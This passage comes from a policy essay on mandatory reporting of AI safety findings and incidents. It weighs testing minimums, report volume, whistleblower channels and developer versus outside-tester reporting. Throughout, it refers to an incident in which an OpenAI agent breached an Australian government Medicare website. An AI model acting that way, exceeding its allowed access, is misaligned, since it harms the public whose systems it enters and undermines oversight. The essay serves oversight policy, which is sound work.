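The government was as responsible as OpenAI for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day, and the warning then moved slowly through the government. In the running case, nine days would be almost a third of the time before the release. A duty to report therefore needs a named office that reads reports when they arrive and can quickly reach people with the power to act.

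Australia now plans to legislate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This reporting would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents but need not be limited to them, so the eventual law could also cover findings, though that isn't guaranteed.

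The reporting deadline is still unknown. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This would combine a reporting duty with limited immunity like that given to pilots, but the immunity would cover the company instead of an individual.

### Would a duty discourage testing?

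Developers can avoid a duty to report test results by not running the tests. Kolt and colleagues, who support more reporting, accept that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Similarly, Wei and Heim note that companies may deliberately keep fewer records of a cybersecurity incident if they fear the records will be used in court.

Arnold and Llerena answer that developers can escape a reporting duty by skipping tests if the law requires them to report their risk assessments but sets no minimum for those assessments. A minimum would prevent this. It is easier to set one in the EU, which already requires evaluations, than in the United States.

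Legislators can set a minimum standard that requires a biology test of a certain length on a version without safeguards, but they cannot easily make a developer's staff try hard to draw out everything the model can do. An outside tester has less reason to hold back, so minimum rules would work better if they also required outside testing and guaranteed the tester enough time.

Periodic reports also give developers less reason to avoid testing. A developer that must report every three months, regardless of its test results, files the same number of reports whether it finds something alarming or skips the test. Arnold and Llerena add that a regular schedule reduces the temptation to rush assessments before a launch. But an urgent finding would still need a separate notice, which the developer could avoid by not running the test.

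Filling in the form takes little effort. Developers have more to fear from what a government might do next, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from their reports, with sanctions for those who negligently or deliberately misreport. This protection cannot guarantee that a government will ignore a serious danger, nor should it. Some developers will therefore always have a reason to test less, so a minimum testing requirement matters more than protection from liability.

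### Would reports overwhelm the authority?

Wei and Heim warn that a broad reporting trigger could bring in more reports than officials can use. Reporting rules can also multiply, as in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 requirements that sometimes overlap.

An authority should be able to handle the number of findings. The aviation system has averaged roughly 40,000 reports a year. Only about ten companies received the European Commission's safety questions for developers of the most advanced models. If each sent one finding a month, the authority would receive about 120 a year. The risk of receiving too many reports is a more serious objection to collecting complaints from millions of chatbot users, whose reports would need a separate route.

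Even 120 reports could be too many for an office with two virologists, which is another reason for the short notices that Arnold and Llerena recommend. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), modelled on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and high-risk biological research, would have developers define in advance which events must be reported. This would make it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing an awkward result, that such results were never reportable. The government would have to check the definitions to keep developers from making them too narrow.

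### Can the system depend on one employee?

Whistleblower protection leads to a report only if someone knows about the danger, understands it and accepts the risk of speaking up. The fraud study shows how high that risk can be. The person might also be wrong. A biologist who sees one test but not the follow-up work could end their own career by reporting a result that the developer had good reason to reject.

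Duties also depend on individuals, because somebody at the developer has to decide that a result meets the legal definition and send the report. The nuclear rule reduces the risk that nobody does this by requiring staff to tell a specified type of officer, who is then personally responsible for notifying the regulator. An AI law could do the same, so that a scientist who raised a concern would be following a procedure rather than defying a manager.

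Protected channels also help enforce the duty to report. An authority is unlikely to catch a company that secretly ignores a reporting law, because it doesn't know there is anything to report. In both the nuclear and car industries, companies failed to report problems or denied them. An employee who knows of the test result can reveal that failure, and would then be reporting a violation as well as a danger. A duty to report findings would therefore make whistleblowing safer even for people existing AI laws leave out.

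### Does only the developer have the data?

Kolt and colleagues assign reporting to developers because they have the most information about their own models. This reasoning clearly applied to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done, the agency had noticed nothing, and no outside researcher could have searched billions of runs on OpenAI's computers.

A company with the best information can also misuse it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report inaccurately or incompletely, by accident or on purpose, and suggest that independent auditors could help detect this. They also propose ways to make honest reporting less risky for developers. A developer could share evidence of a dangerous capability with only some government bodies, and other developers could receive a version without the company's name. However, they could easily guess the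 name if only one company had run that kind of test.

The argument is weaker when an outsider made the finding. In the running case, the tester has its own results, while the developer knows how it trained the model, how its own biology tests went and what safeguards it plans to add. An official needs both to judge who is right. If only the developer has to report, the official gets the tester's evidence through the company that disputes it. If only the tester can report, the official may not learn that the developer repeated the experiment and got a different answer. A law could avoid both problems by letting the tester send a short notice on day 0 and giving the developer a few days to reply with its data.
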